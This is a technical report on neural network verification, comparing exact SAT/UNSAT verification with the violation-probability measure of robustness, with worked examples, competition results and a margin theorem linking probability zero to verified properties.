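# Measuring neural network robustness as the probability that a property is violated, and how this relates to exact verification

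## Properties of neural networks and the yes-or-no question of exact verification

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a set such as "all images that differ from this one by a barely visible amount" has far too many members to try one by one. Exact verification answers the yes-or-no question of whether any input in the set violates the requirement. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argued that most applications instead need an estimate of how probable a violation is when inputs are drawn from a chosen probability distribution.

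### Networks, properties and allowed inputs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and returns another list, usually one score for each possible answer. It computes the output through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has fixed the weights, the same input always gives the same output, so any randomness has to come from the choice of input.

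A property is a requirement on the output that must hold for every input in an allowed set E. Webb and colleagues encode it as a property function s, which takes an input x, runs the network and returns a single number. The input x violates the property exactly when s(x) ≥ 0. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses the opposite sign convention, in which a value of zero or more means that the input satisfies the property.

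The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that researchers use, which consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs give the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs score five steering decisions such as "hard left" and "soft left". The system advises the decision with the lowest score. The networks come with ten properties, each with its own input constraints, which define E. If a property forbids "hard left" throughout some E, s(x) can be the lowest of the other four scores minus the score of "hard left". It is then zero exactly when "hard left" ties for the lowest score, and positive when "hard left" alone has the lowest score.

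The other example is an image classifier. For an image x′ that the network labels correctly, E contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x′ by at most some small ε. The label must not change anywhere in E. Here s(x) is the largest wrong-class score minus the right-class score. If the network gives the correct class, "stop sign", a score of 4.1 and the runner-up 3.0, then s = −1.1. If a perturbation changes those scores to 3.4 and 3.6, then s = 0.2 and the perturbed image is called an adversarial example.

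The formula takes a maximum because any one wrong class is enough for a violation. When a violation requires several conditions at once, a minimum replaces the maximum. Quite complicated requirements therefore reduce to one number with a threshold at zero.

### SAT, UNSAT and what a verifier owes its user

Exact verification checks whether E contains any x with s(x) ≥ 0. The verdict is SAT (satisfiable) if such an x exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) otherwise. The terms come from logic and are counterintuitive here, because SAT means that the conditions describing a violation can be satisfied, and so the property does not hold.

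SAT and UNSAT also need different evidence. A single violating input, called a counterexample, proves SAT, and anyone can check it by running the network once. UNSAT is a claim about every point of E, usually infinitely many, so running the network on examples cannot prove it.

Boetius and colleagues define two desirable qualities in a verifier. It is sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and complete if, for any network, it produces one or the other in finite time. Completeness matters because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. However, completeness does not limit the running time, and a complete verifier can easily take longer than its user can wait.

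SobolBox, one of the tools at the 2026 competition, gives up soundness. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT when it finds no violation there. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, and the judges counted two of the tool's results as wrong.

The definition does not account for rounding in computer arithmetic. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run on rounded numbers, so a point almost exactly on the boundary s(x) = 0 may count as a violation on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on outputs so that tools would not lose points over such cases. They acknowledge that no such rule makes the result for borderline inputs independent of the implementation.

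### Interval bounds, and how splitting makes them complete

The simplest way to reason about infinitely many inputs at once is to pass ranges through the network instead of single points. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network small enough to do this by hand. Its two inputs are x₁, which ranges from −2 to 2, and x₂, which ranges from −1 to 3.

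The first hidden layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂. The first sum is smallest when both inputs are smallest, giving −4 − 1 = −5, and largest when both are largest, giving 4 + 3 = 7. The second ranges from −6 − 4 = −10 to 6 + 12 = 18. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the layer's two outputs, a and b, lie in [0, 7] and [0, 18].

The next layer computes 4a − 2b and 2a + b, and the same reasoning gives the ranges [0, 28] and [0, 32] after ReLU. The output is the second value minus twice the first, so it lies between −56 and 32.

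That range is correct but loose. Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range with an optimisation solver and got roughly −33 to 18.9. The gap arises because interval arithmetic allows a and b to reach their extremes together, although a = 7 requires the input (2, 3) and b = 18 requires (−2, 3).

Now suppose the property requires the output to stay below 25, so that s is the output minus 25. The property holds by a comfortable margin, but an upper bound of 32 cannot prove it. The remedy is to split E into pieces and bound the output on each one separately.

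| Range of x₁ (x₂ from −1 to 3) | Interval bounds on the output | Below 25? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −56 to 32 | undecided |
| −2 to 0 | −24 to 24 | yes |
| 0 to 2 | −56 to 26 | undecided |
| 0 to 1 | −40 to 22 | yes |
| 1 to 2 | −54 to 23 | yes |

The three pieces marked "yes" cover all of E, so the verdict is UNSAT. If the limit were 15, a single evaluation would be enough to prove SAT, because the input (0, 3) gives an output of 18.

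This procedure of bounding, splitting the undecided pieces and bounding again is called branch and bound. It makes an incomplete method complete because the bounds approach the true values as the pieces shrink. The exception is a borderline property whose largest s is exactly zero, for which the splitting may never end.

A verifier can check a ReLU network exactly by splitting on neurons, treating separately the case where a neuron's sum is positive and the case where it is not. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, and linear programming gives an exact answer. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so the search must end. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, so whether the search is practical depends on how many combinations the verifier can discard without checking them.

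### Why the problem is hard in general

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver for ReLU networks, tested it on ACAS Xu, and handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also argued that the decision problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that a fast general method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

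One of the competition's benchmarks encodes logical formulas of a standard hard type as ReLU networks, each with a single hidden layer. A network has a violating input exactly when some assignment of true and false to its formula's variables satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve the formulas quickly too.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the earlier proofs but no reason to doubt the claim, and gave a different argument for it. They attribute the difficulty to the ReLU neurons rather than the input values, which is consistent with the 2ⁿ combinations described above. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one layer.

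So no verifier is likely to have a running time that grows only polynomially with network size on every instance. This worst-case limit doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. The evidence on that comes from competitions.

### What exact verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

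The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds that are tighter than intervals. It solved 3,164 of those instances, 1,182 of them SAT and 1,982 UNSAT. It gave one incorrect result, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from the usual search methods. Its results on five of the benchmarks illustrate its range of performance.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
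|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 123 of 200 |
| Hard instances from networks trained for robustness | not given | 38 of 60 |

ACAS Xu is effectively no longer a challenge. Three tools solved every instance within 116 seconds each. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

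In the rest of the table, the tool's success does not follow network size. It handled every property of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the properties for transformers some two thousand times smaller. The allowed set is probably part of the reason, since some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel vary. The kind of non-linearity is another part, because a transformer's attention mechanism is harder to bound than a ReLU.

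The percentages need some care because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed instances that a basic method could prove, and the last row deliberately over-samples slow cases. When the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on all 60,000 properties behind that last row, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, about 5% timed out overall, and 14% for the worst network.

Another tool, ACT, claimed to solve all 200 transformer instances, but this is weak evidence that its answers were correct. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a wrong UNSAT answer there would probably go unnoticed, and ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere.

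These transformers have two or three layers. The regular track's one language benchmark verifies a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, whose input is 30 numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model. Exact verification has advanced considerably since 2018, when Webb and colleagues wrote that it did not scale to image classifiers with input dimensions in the hundreds. The VGG16 network, by comparison, has about 150,000 inputs. For large networks with wide allowed sets, however, a verdict is still far from guaranteed.

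### Two complaints about the exact question

Webb and colleagues raise two objections to the classical approach. The first is that a SAT result, which means the verifier found a counterexample, shows that a network is imperfect but not how imperfect. The verifier returns the same result for a network that fails on a tiny fraction of E and one that fails on a third of it. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a one-pixel change that invalidates an entire region.

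This complaint is serious because SAT is the normal outcome for many networks. On the sentence classifiers just mentioned, α,β-CROWN returned SAT for 662 of 1,080 properties, each time with a single violating point that need not correspond to any actual sentence. Exact methods can in principle find more than one counterexample. The tool NNV can construct the complete set when its exact analysis finishes, but this takes more work than reaching a yes-or-no verdict, and the verdict itself does not include the set.

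The second objection is that proving UNSAT may take too much computation. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some violations, and even if it had none, it would probably be too large for anyone to prove that. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. The competition results have weakened this objection for moderately sized image networks, but they don't affect the first objection, which would hold even if verification took no computation.

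A common graded alternative is the distance from a given input to its nearest violation, also called the minimum adversarial distortion. For the image classifier, this is the smallest ε at which the verdict changes from UNSAT to SAT, so finding it exactly means solving a series of verification problems. The distance shows whether an invisible change is enough to fool a network or a visible one is needed.

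The distance to the nearest violation does not measure how common violations are. Two images may both have their nearest violation at a distance of 0.05, even if the first has one isolated violation and the second has violations in almost every direction. The distance must also be measured from a central input, which an ACAS Xu property lacks because it covers a whole region of flight situations.

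Webb and colleagues grant that the nearest counterexample may be what matters against an effective adversary, who will search for it. They intend their own measure, the violation probability, for inputs that arise by chance.

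## The violation probability as a graded measure

Webb and colleagues build the violation probability from a trained network, a property function s and an input distribution p. If X is an input drawn at random from p, the violation probability is

I[p, s] = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx.

The indicator function 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 if x violates the property and 0 otherwise. The density p(x) weights each value by how likely inputs near x are, and the integral adds up the weighted values over the input space. Because the density integrates to 1, the result is the indicator's expected value, which is the probability that an input drawn from p violates the property.

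For example, suppose E held only four inputs, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second and fourth violated the property. The violation probability would be 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets the violation probability as a long-run frequency, the share of violations in an endless series of independent draws. Zhao also describes it more loosely as the proportion of inputs in the region that violate the property. This is correct only when p is uniform, so that regions of equal volume are equally likely. In the four-input example, half of the inputs violate the property, but the violation probability is 0.4.

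### What follows from the definition

A violation probability of 1 means that a random input violates the property with certainty, while Webb and colleagues equate a probability of 0 with verification. A value in between can be compared with an acceptable level of risk. Safety engineers already work this way with systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, whose reliability they state as a probability of failure per demand. Zhao warns, however, that a figure for one network does not apply to the whole system, which may have backups and human supervision.

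For a fixed p, the violation probability cannot fall when the violation set grows, because turning a 0 into a 1 never lowers the sum. So if a change to a network repairs some violations and creates none, the violation probability cannot rise. The converse is false, because a network with a lower violation probability may still violate the property at inputs that another network handles correctly.

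The violation probabilities of several properties are also easy to combine. The probability of violating at least one property is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If ten properties each have a violation probability of 0.001, the probability of violating at least one is at most 0.01.

The definition needs only the value of s at a given input, which usually takes one run of the network. Interval bounds and branch and bound need the weights and a way to bound every non-linear function inside the network. The violation probability is defined in the same way for a ReLU network, a transformer or a system available only through a remote interface. However, Webb and colleagues call the integral intractable and estimate it by sampling.

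### An example small enough to solve exactly

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons copy the inputs unchanged because neither is negative, and the output is x₁ + x₂. The property is that the output stays below a limit c, so s = x₁ + x₂ − c. The input distribution p is uniform on the unit square.

The output is largest, at 2, in the corner where both inputs equal 1. For c between 1 and 2, the violation set is a right-angled triangle in that corner, bounded by the line x₁ + x₂ = c. Its two shorter sides have length 2 − c. The square has area 1, so the triangle's area is the violation probability:

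I = (2 − c)² / 2.

| Limit c | Exact verdict | Violation probability | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | SAT | 0.5 | 1 draw in 2 |
| 1.5 | SAT | 0.125 | 1 draw in 8 |
| 1.9 | SAT | 0.005 | 1 draw in 200 |
| 1.99 | SAT | 0.00005 | 1 draw in 20,000 |
| 2.1 | UNSAT | 0 | never |

An exact verifier returns SAT for both c = 1.5 and c = 1.9, with the corner point (1, 1) as the counterexample in both cases. However, the violation probability is 25 times smaller at c = 1.9, because the triangle's sides are five times shorter and its area scales with the square of their length.

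The contrast grows with the number of inputs. If the network adds up ten inputs instead of two, and the limit lies 0.5 below the maximum of 10, the violation probability is 0.5¹⁰/10!, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the limit lies 0.1 below the maximum, the probability is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, some ten million times smaller, but the verdict is SAT in both cases. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, which is one reason researchers in this field often work with the logarithm of the probability.

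Webb and colleagues found a similarly wide spread of violation probabilities in the CollisionDetection benchmark. It consists of a small network that classifies whether two cars' trajectories will collide, and 500 properties, 172 of them SAT. They drew ten billion uniform inputs for each property. Violations were common for some of the SAT properties, but for 8 others no draw produced a violation, so their violation probabilities are almost certainly below one in a billion.

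### How far s exceeds zero

The indicator is 1 whether s(x) is 0.001 or 1,000, so the violation probability does not measure the size of a violation. For instance, we can keep c = 1.5 and add a neuron to the example network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with four times its value added to the output. The output is unchanged below the limit but rises five times as steeply above it. The violation set is the same triangle and the violation probability is still 0.125, but the largest value of s increases from 0.5 to 2.5.

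The exceedance curve, P(s(X) ≥ t) as a function of the threshold t, does distinguish the two networks. The violation probability is its value at t = 0.

| Threshold t | P(s(X) ≥ t), original network | P(s(X) ≥ t), steeper network |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.045 |

The curve to the left of zero shows how many inputs come close to violating the property. In both networks, about 16% of inputs satisfy it by a margin of 0.25 or less, which is the difference between the first two rows. The same curve also gives the violation probability for any other limit, since the output exceeds 1.5 + t exactly when s exceeds t. For the original network, the curve's value at t = 0.4 is 0.005, the figure found above for c = 1.9.

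*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) states the estimation problem in this general form, as the probability that a model's output reaches a chosen threshold, and gives a statistical robustness metric as one example. In another example, the conditions that make a vehicle crash are too complicated to describe directly, but an engineer can train a network to recognise them. The probability that the network's output reaches the threshold then approximates the probability of a crash, rather than measuring the network's own robustness.

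Several single-number summaries also reflect the size of violations. Zhao lists conditional value-at-risk, which averages s over a chosen worst fraction of the draws. For the worst 12.5% of draws in the example, it is about 0.17 for the original network and 0.83 for the steeper one. Another summary is the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest level that s exceeds with probability at most ρ. For ρ = 0.005, it is 0.4 for the original network and 2.0 for the steeper one.

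Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, replace the indicator with a general loss function, which can grow with the size of the error. One of their reasons is that training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient of the quantity to be improved, and an indicator has no useful gradient because it is flat everywhere except at its jump.

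But ignoring the size of s also has an advantage. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its labels and violation probability unchanged but stretches the exceedance curve tenfold. The curves of two classifiers are therefore comparable only if their scores share a scale. A large s also isn't necessarily a harmful violation, because s measures distance from a threshold in the network's output, and the harm depends on what happens outside the network.

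### First evidence: a network during robust training

The arithmetic shows that the violation probability can distinguish cases with the same verdict. Whether these differences are informative for trained networks has to be tested by experiment. Webb and colleagues published the first evidence in 2019, after following one network as a training method made it more robust.

Wong and Kolter (2017) devised the method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It encloses all the outputs that a perturbed image could produce in a larger, simpler set, and trains the network to perform well at the worst point of that set. To get this simpler set, the method loosens the constraint on each ReLU neuron's output. If a neuron's sum can lie anywhere between −5 and 7, the method allows any output in the triangle between the ReLU function and the straight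 line joining its two end points. At a sum of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to about 2.9.

If even the worst point of the enlarged set gives the right class, no perturbation within the allowed size can change the label, and the image is certified robust. Otherwise, the image may or may not be robust. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a classifier with a guaranteed test error below 5.8% against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

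Webb and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and then for 100 more with this method. They increased the perturbation size used in training from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs with the method. At intervals they estimated the violation probability around 50 test images, for perturbations of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and treated anything below e⁻²⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero.

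At perturbation size 0.1, the network was already robust for most images before it was trained against small perturbations. At 0.2, this training clearly helped. At 0.3, robustness started to fall after about 20 epochs, so the training eventually made the network more vulnerable to large perturbations. The effect varied greatly between images, and one image was still not robust at size 0.1 when training ended.

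For an image that has some violation at size 0.3 throughout training, an exact verifier would return SAT at every epoch, so its verdicts would not show the decline. The certificates could not show it either, because computing them for sizes 0.2 and 0.3 exhausted the graphics card's memory at every epoch, as it did for size 0.1 before epoch 32. This memory limit was specific to the tools of that time, but an exact verifier would return the same SAT verdicts regardless.

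This evidence is modest, since it comes from one small network and 50 images (40 according to the paper's appendix), with no independent check that the decline at 0.3 was real. The improvement at 0.2 mainly suggests that the estimates move in the expected direction. Much of the scale also covers probabilities too small for random inputs to cause a violation in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a system processing a billion random inputs every second would take about 3,000 years, on average, to produce its first violation. A change from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ may be useful for understanding how training alters a network, but it makes no practical difference to the risk from random inputs.

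### Probabilistic robustness, the complement

Most later papers keep the definition but report one minus its value, which they call probabilistic robustness. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, for example, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) call I[p, s] probabilistic vulnerability and define probabilistic robustness as 1 − I[p, s]. Both values carry the same information, but the complement makes rare violations harder to compare. In the two-input example, 0.125 and 0.005 become 0.875 and 0.995, so a 25-fold difference in risk looks like an improvement of about 14%.

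Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) arrived at a similar idea in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, a few months after the first version of the paper by Webb and colleagues. They call a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε under the input distribution. Like exact verification, this definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but it allows a failure probability of up to ε. It doesn't distinguish a network just within that limit from one far within it.

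Papers also differ on what counts as a violation for a classifier. Zhao compares the label of the perturbed image with the network's label for the original image, whereas *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the true label. The two comparisons are equivalent only if the network classifies the original correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that under definitions like Zhao's, a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. *PRBench* avoids this problem by excluding images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation.

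To describe a whole network, Wang and colleagues average over both the data and the perturbations, which gives the probability that a random image with a random perturbation gets the wrong label. They argue that worst-case scores can mislead when perturbations are random. Their example is a hypothetical network for medical images that withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under ordinary noise on the rest. A network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall would misdiagnose fewer patients, even if it withstood every perturbation on far fewer scans.

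*PRBench* compares 229 trained models, which makes its evidence much broader than the 2019 experiment's. The results for three versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 show what the grading adds. Adversarial training, in the last row, means training on the most damaging perturbations an attack can find.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks | Probabilistic robustness, uniform noise up to 0.1 |
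|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 61.65% |
| With uniform random noise | 0.0% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (PGD attack) | 46.34% | 96.59% |

Ordinary training and training with noise have equally bad worst-case scores. But random noise changes the predicted label about 38% of the time after ordinary training and about 18% of the time after training with noise. This difference matters when inputs are noisy and users are not hostile.

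An average over images can still hide large differences between them. For noise of up to 0.03, the ordinarily trained network has an average violation probability of 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of images have a violation probability of at most 1%. If both figures refer to the same noise, the remaining tenth of the images must average at least 14%.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* reports further pairs of networks that have almost no accuracy under attack but differ greatly in probabilistic robustness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's probabilistic robustness at a perturbation scale of 0.1 is 49.82% after ordinary training and 88.88% after training against a simple one-step attack. For a wider network, the figures are 56.99% and 79.79%, but at a scale of 0.2 they are 20.85% and 21.04%, so the benefit almost disappears.

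That resembles the 2019 finding that robustness to small perturbations need not extend to larger ones, though it sometimes does. In *PRBench*, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was apparently trained on perturbations of at most about 0.03, yet it still scored 94.85% under noise of up to 0.12. The ordinarily trained network scored 47.07% under the same noise.

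## When probability zero means the property is verified

Webb and colleagues write that a violation probability of zero "corresponds to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network", but they give no proof. Their statement combines two claims. The first is that the violation probability is zero if no allowed input violates the property, which is true under one mild condition. The second is the converse, which is false in general because some allowed inputs can violate the property even when the violation probability is zero. The converse becomes nearly true under conditions on both the network and the input distribution, and a small safety margin removes the remaining exception.

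In what follows, SAT and UNSAT stand for the facts about E, whether or not any tool has established them.

### From UNSAT to probability zero

If no input in E violates the property, the indicator in the integral is 0 at every point of E. As long as p puts all its probability on E, the integral I[p, s] is therefore 0. This holds for any network and any shape of E.

The condition on p matters because common noise distributions give some probability to inputs outside the allowed range. Gaussian noise on a pixel, for example, can exceed any limit ε. In the two-input example, where the output x₁ + x₂ must stay below c and E is the unit square, the verdict for c = 2.1 is UNSAT. But if p is uniform on the larger square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1.1, the sum can reach 2.2, and the violation probability is about 0.004 even though no allowed input violates the property. Wang, Zhang and colleagues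 (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, rule this out by assuming that the noise has no probability outside the allowed range.

Some later papers state only that the probability of a violation is 0 if the property holds, and don't claim the reverse. Wang and colleagues, who generalised the measure in 2019, write that the probability is 0 if there is no adversarial example in the support of the perturbation distribution, which is roughly the region where its draws can land. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses the share of E's volume on which the output is acceptable, and notes that this share is 1 if the property holds.

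### From probability zero to UNSAT

The reverse claim can fail because a nonempty set of inputs can have probability zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that if p has a density, every single point has probability zero. So does every finite or countable set of points, and every line or circle in the plane. These are null sets. A random draw lands in a given null set with probability zero, but anyone who knows where the set is can still feed the network an input from it.

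If I[p, s] = 0, then s(x) ≤ 0 for every x in E, provided that two premises hold. The first is that s is continuous on E, so a small enough change in the input changes s by as little as we like. The second is that p has full support on E, which means that every nonempty open subset of E has positive probability.

To prove this, suppose that s(x₀) = h > 0 at some allowed input x₀. By continuity, s stays above h/2 at every allowed input closer to x₀ than some distance r > 0. These inputs form an open part of E, so they have positive probability, and all of them violate the property. The violation probability is therefore positive, so if it is zero, no such x₀ exists.

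Many networks satisfy the continuity premise, because weighted sums, ReLU, maxima and minima are continuous, and so is any s built from them. Boetius and colleagues assume a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output can change, and they note that many common architectures meet it. A uniform distribution over a box of allowed perturbations has full support on that box. The image experiments of Webb and colleagues therefore satisfy both premises.

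However, the proof only shows that s ≤ 0, and UNSAT requires s < 0. In the two-input example with c = 2, s = x₁ + x₂ − 2, which is zero at the corner (1, 1) and negative everywhere else. The corner counts as a violation, so the verdict is SAT. But the violation set is a single point, and the formula (2 − c)²/2 gives a violation probability of exactly 0.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that, when an adversary is looking for counterexamples, their method may miss those whose probability is too small or that even lie in a set of measure zero under the input distribution. This qualifies their earlier statement about formally verifiable networks.

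Under the two premises, a SAT property can have violation probability zero only if the largest value of s is exactly 0, because the proof rules out positive values. In the example, this mismatch occurs only at c = 2. At c = 1.999 the violation probability is 0.0000005, and at c = 2.001 the property is UNSAT.

The gap also depends on whether a value of exactly zero counts as a violation. Boetius and colleagues treat zero as satisfying the property, so a violation needs a strict inequality. Probability zero and UNSAT then coincide under the two premises. Webb and colleagues are not entirely consistent, because they define a violation by s(x) ≥ 0 but describe the verifiers for the CollisionDetection benchmark as confirming a counterexample with s(x) > 0.

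Ties can matter much more if s is zero over a whole region. Suppose a final ReLU neuron outputs s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which is 0 on most of the unit square. The violation probability is then 1 if a tie counts as a violation and 0.125 if it doesn't.

### Closing the gap with a margin

We can remove the exception by using the exceedance curve, P(s(X) ≥ t), to measure the probability that an input violates the property or comes within a small distance δ of violating it. We derived the following result and its proof for this report; they do not come from the cited papers.

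**Margin theorem.** Let E be closed and bounded, let s be continuous on E, and let the support of p be E. Then the property is UNSAT exactly when P(s(X) ≥ −δ) = 0 for some δ > 0.

Proof. Suppose first that the property is UNSAT, so s is negative at every point of E. Since s is continuous and E is closed and bounded, s has a maximum value m on E, and m is negative. Let δ = −m/2, which is positive. Then s(x) ≤ m < −δ for every allowed input x, so the probability that s(x) ≥ −δ is zero.

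Now suppose that P(s(X) ≥ −δ) = 0 for some δ > 0. The function s + δ is continuous, and the probability that it is zero or more is zero. By the earlier result, s + δ ≤ 0 everywhere on E. So s ≤ −δ < 0 everywhere, and the property is UNSAT. ∎

The two-input example shows how the margin separates the cases.

| Limit c | Exact verdict | P(s(X) ≥ 0) | P(s(X) ≥ −0.05) | P(s(X) ≥ −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
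| 1.9 | SAT | 0.005 | 0.01125 | 0.045 |
| 2.0 | SAT | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.02 |
| 2.1 | UNSAT | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

The violation probability is zero for both c = 2.0 and c = 2.1. With a margin of 0.05, it remains zero only for c = 2.1, the UNSAT case. With a margin of 0.2 (last column), it is positive for c = 2.1 too, because s reaches −0.1 at the corner. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only one positive margin at which the probability is zero. No such margin exists for c = 2.0, because the probability is δ²/2 for every margin δ up to 1.

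The theorem requires E to be closed because otherwise s can approach zero without reaching it. If we remove the top and right edges of the square, x₁ + x₂ is always below 2, so the verdict at c = 2 becomes UNSAT. But x₁ + x₂ can still get arbitrarily close to 2, so P(s(X) ≥ −δ) stays positive for every δ > 0. Webb and colleagues define the allowed image perturbations with a strict inequality in one place, which excludes the boundary, and with "at most ε" in another. The full theorem applies only to the second definition, but a probability of zero implies UNSAT under both.

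We can also state the result using the essential supremum of s, the lowest level that s exceeds with probability zero. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a weaker adversary than the true maximum, because it ignores the values of s on sets of probability zero. When s is continuous and p has full support, the two are equal, because the earlier proof, applied to s minus any level, shows that a level exceeded with probability zero is exceeded nowhere. So under the theorem's conditions, the property is UNSAT exactly when the essential supremum of s is below zero.

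### What happens when a premise fails

The margin only resolves exact ties. If p lacks full support or s is discontinuous, the probability can still be zero despite large or obvious violations.

A distribution confined to a thin surface can give a violation probability of 0 even when the region contains violations. In the two-input example with c = 1.5, an eighth of the square violates the property. If x₂ is always 0 and x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, every draw lies on the bottom edge, where the output is at most 1 and s is at most −0.5. The violation probability is then 0, and it stays 0 with a margin of 0.25. The verdict on the square is SAT in both cases because the square contains violating inputs.

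This resembles a common picture of image data, in which natural images lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible pixel values. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) studies perturbations perpendicular to such a surface. Its proof includes the caveat that zero risk means only that the data points with adversarial perturbations form a set of measure zero, so such points may still exist. The argument for this part again uses one vulnerable point to establish an open set of them, which must have positive measure.

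The same failure occurs when p leaves out a region of E with nonzero volume. If both inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.7, their sum never exceeds 1.4, so at c = 1.5 the violation probability is 0 even though a whole triangle of inputs violates the property. An engineer could easily do this by accident, for example by building p for an aircraft system from 10,000 recorded encounters and giving each equal probability. The violation probability is then the failure rate on those recordings, and zero means that the network passed 10,000 tests.

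A simple formal fix is to draw from p 99.9% of the time and uniformly from E the rest of the time. The mixture has full support on a box-shaped E, and its violation probability differs from the original by at most 0.001. But this only restores the implication that probability zero means the property is verified. Violations in the region that p neglects now add a small positive amount to the violation probability, and someone still has to detect it.

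Continuity fails when a value computed by a network or the code around it jumps abruptly. For example, a network might have two neurons with a step function, which outputs 1 if its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise. One receives x₁ − 0.5 and the other receives 0.5 − x₁. If x₁ is exactly 0.5, both output 1 and their sum is 2. For any other x₁, exactly one outputs 1 and the sum is 1. If the property requires the sum to stay below 1.5, then s is 0.5 on the line x₁ = 0.5 and −0.5 everywhere else.

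The whole line violates the property by a wide margin. But under a uniform distribution, the line has probability zero, and so does the event s(X) ≥ −0.25. The maximum of s is 0.5, while its essential supremum is −0.5. The function s is continuous everywhere except on that line. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness* notes that most machine learning methods assume continuity only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a null set. This assumption is enough for statements about averages, but not for deducing UNSAT from a probability of zero.

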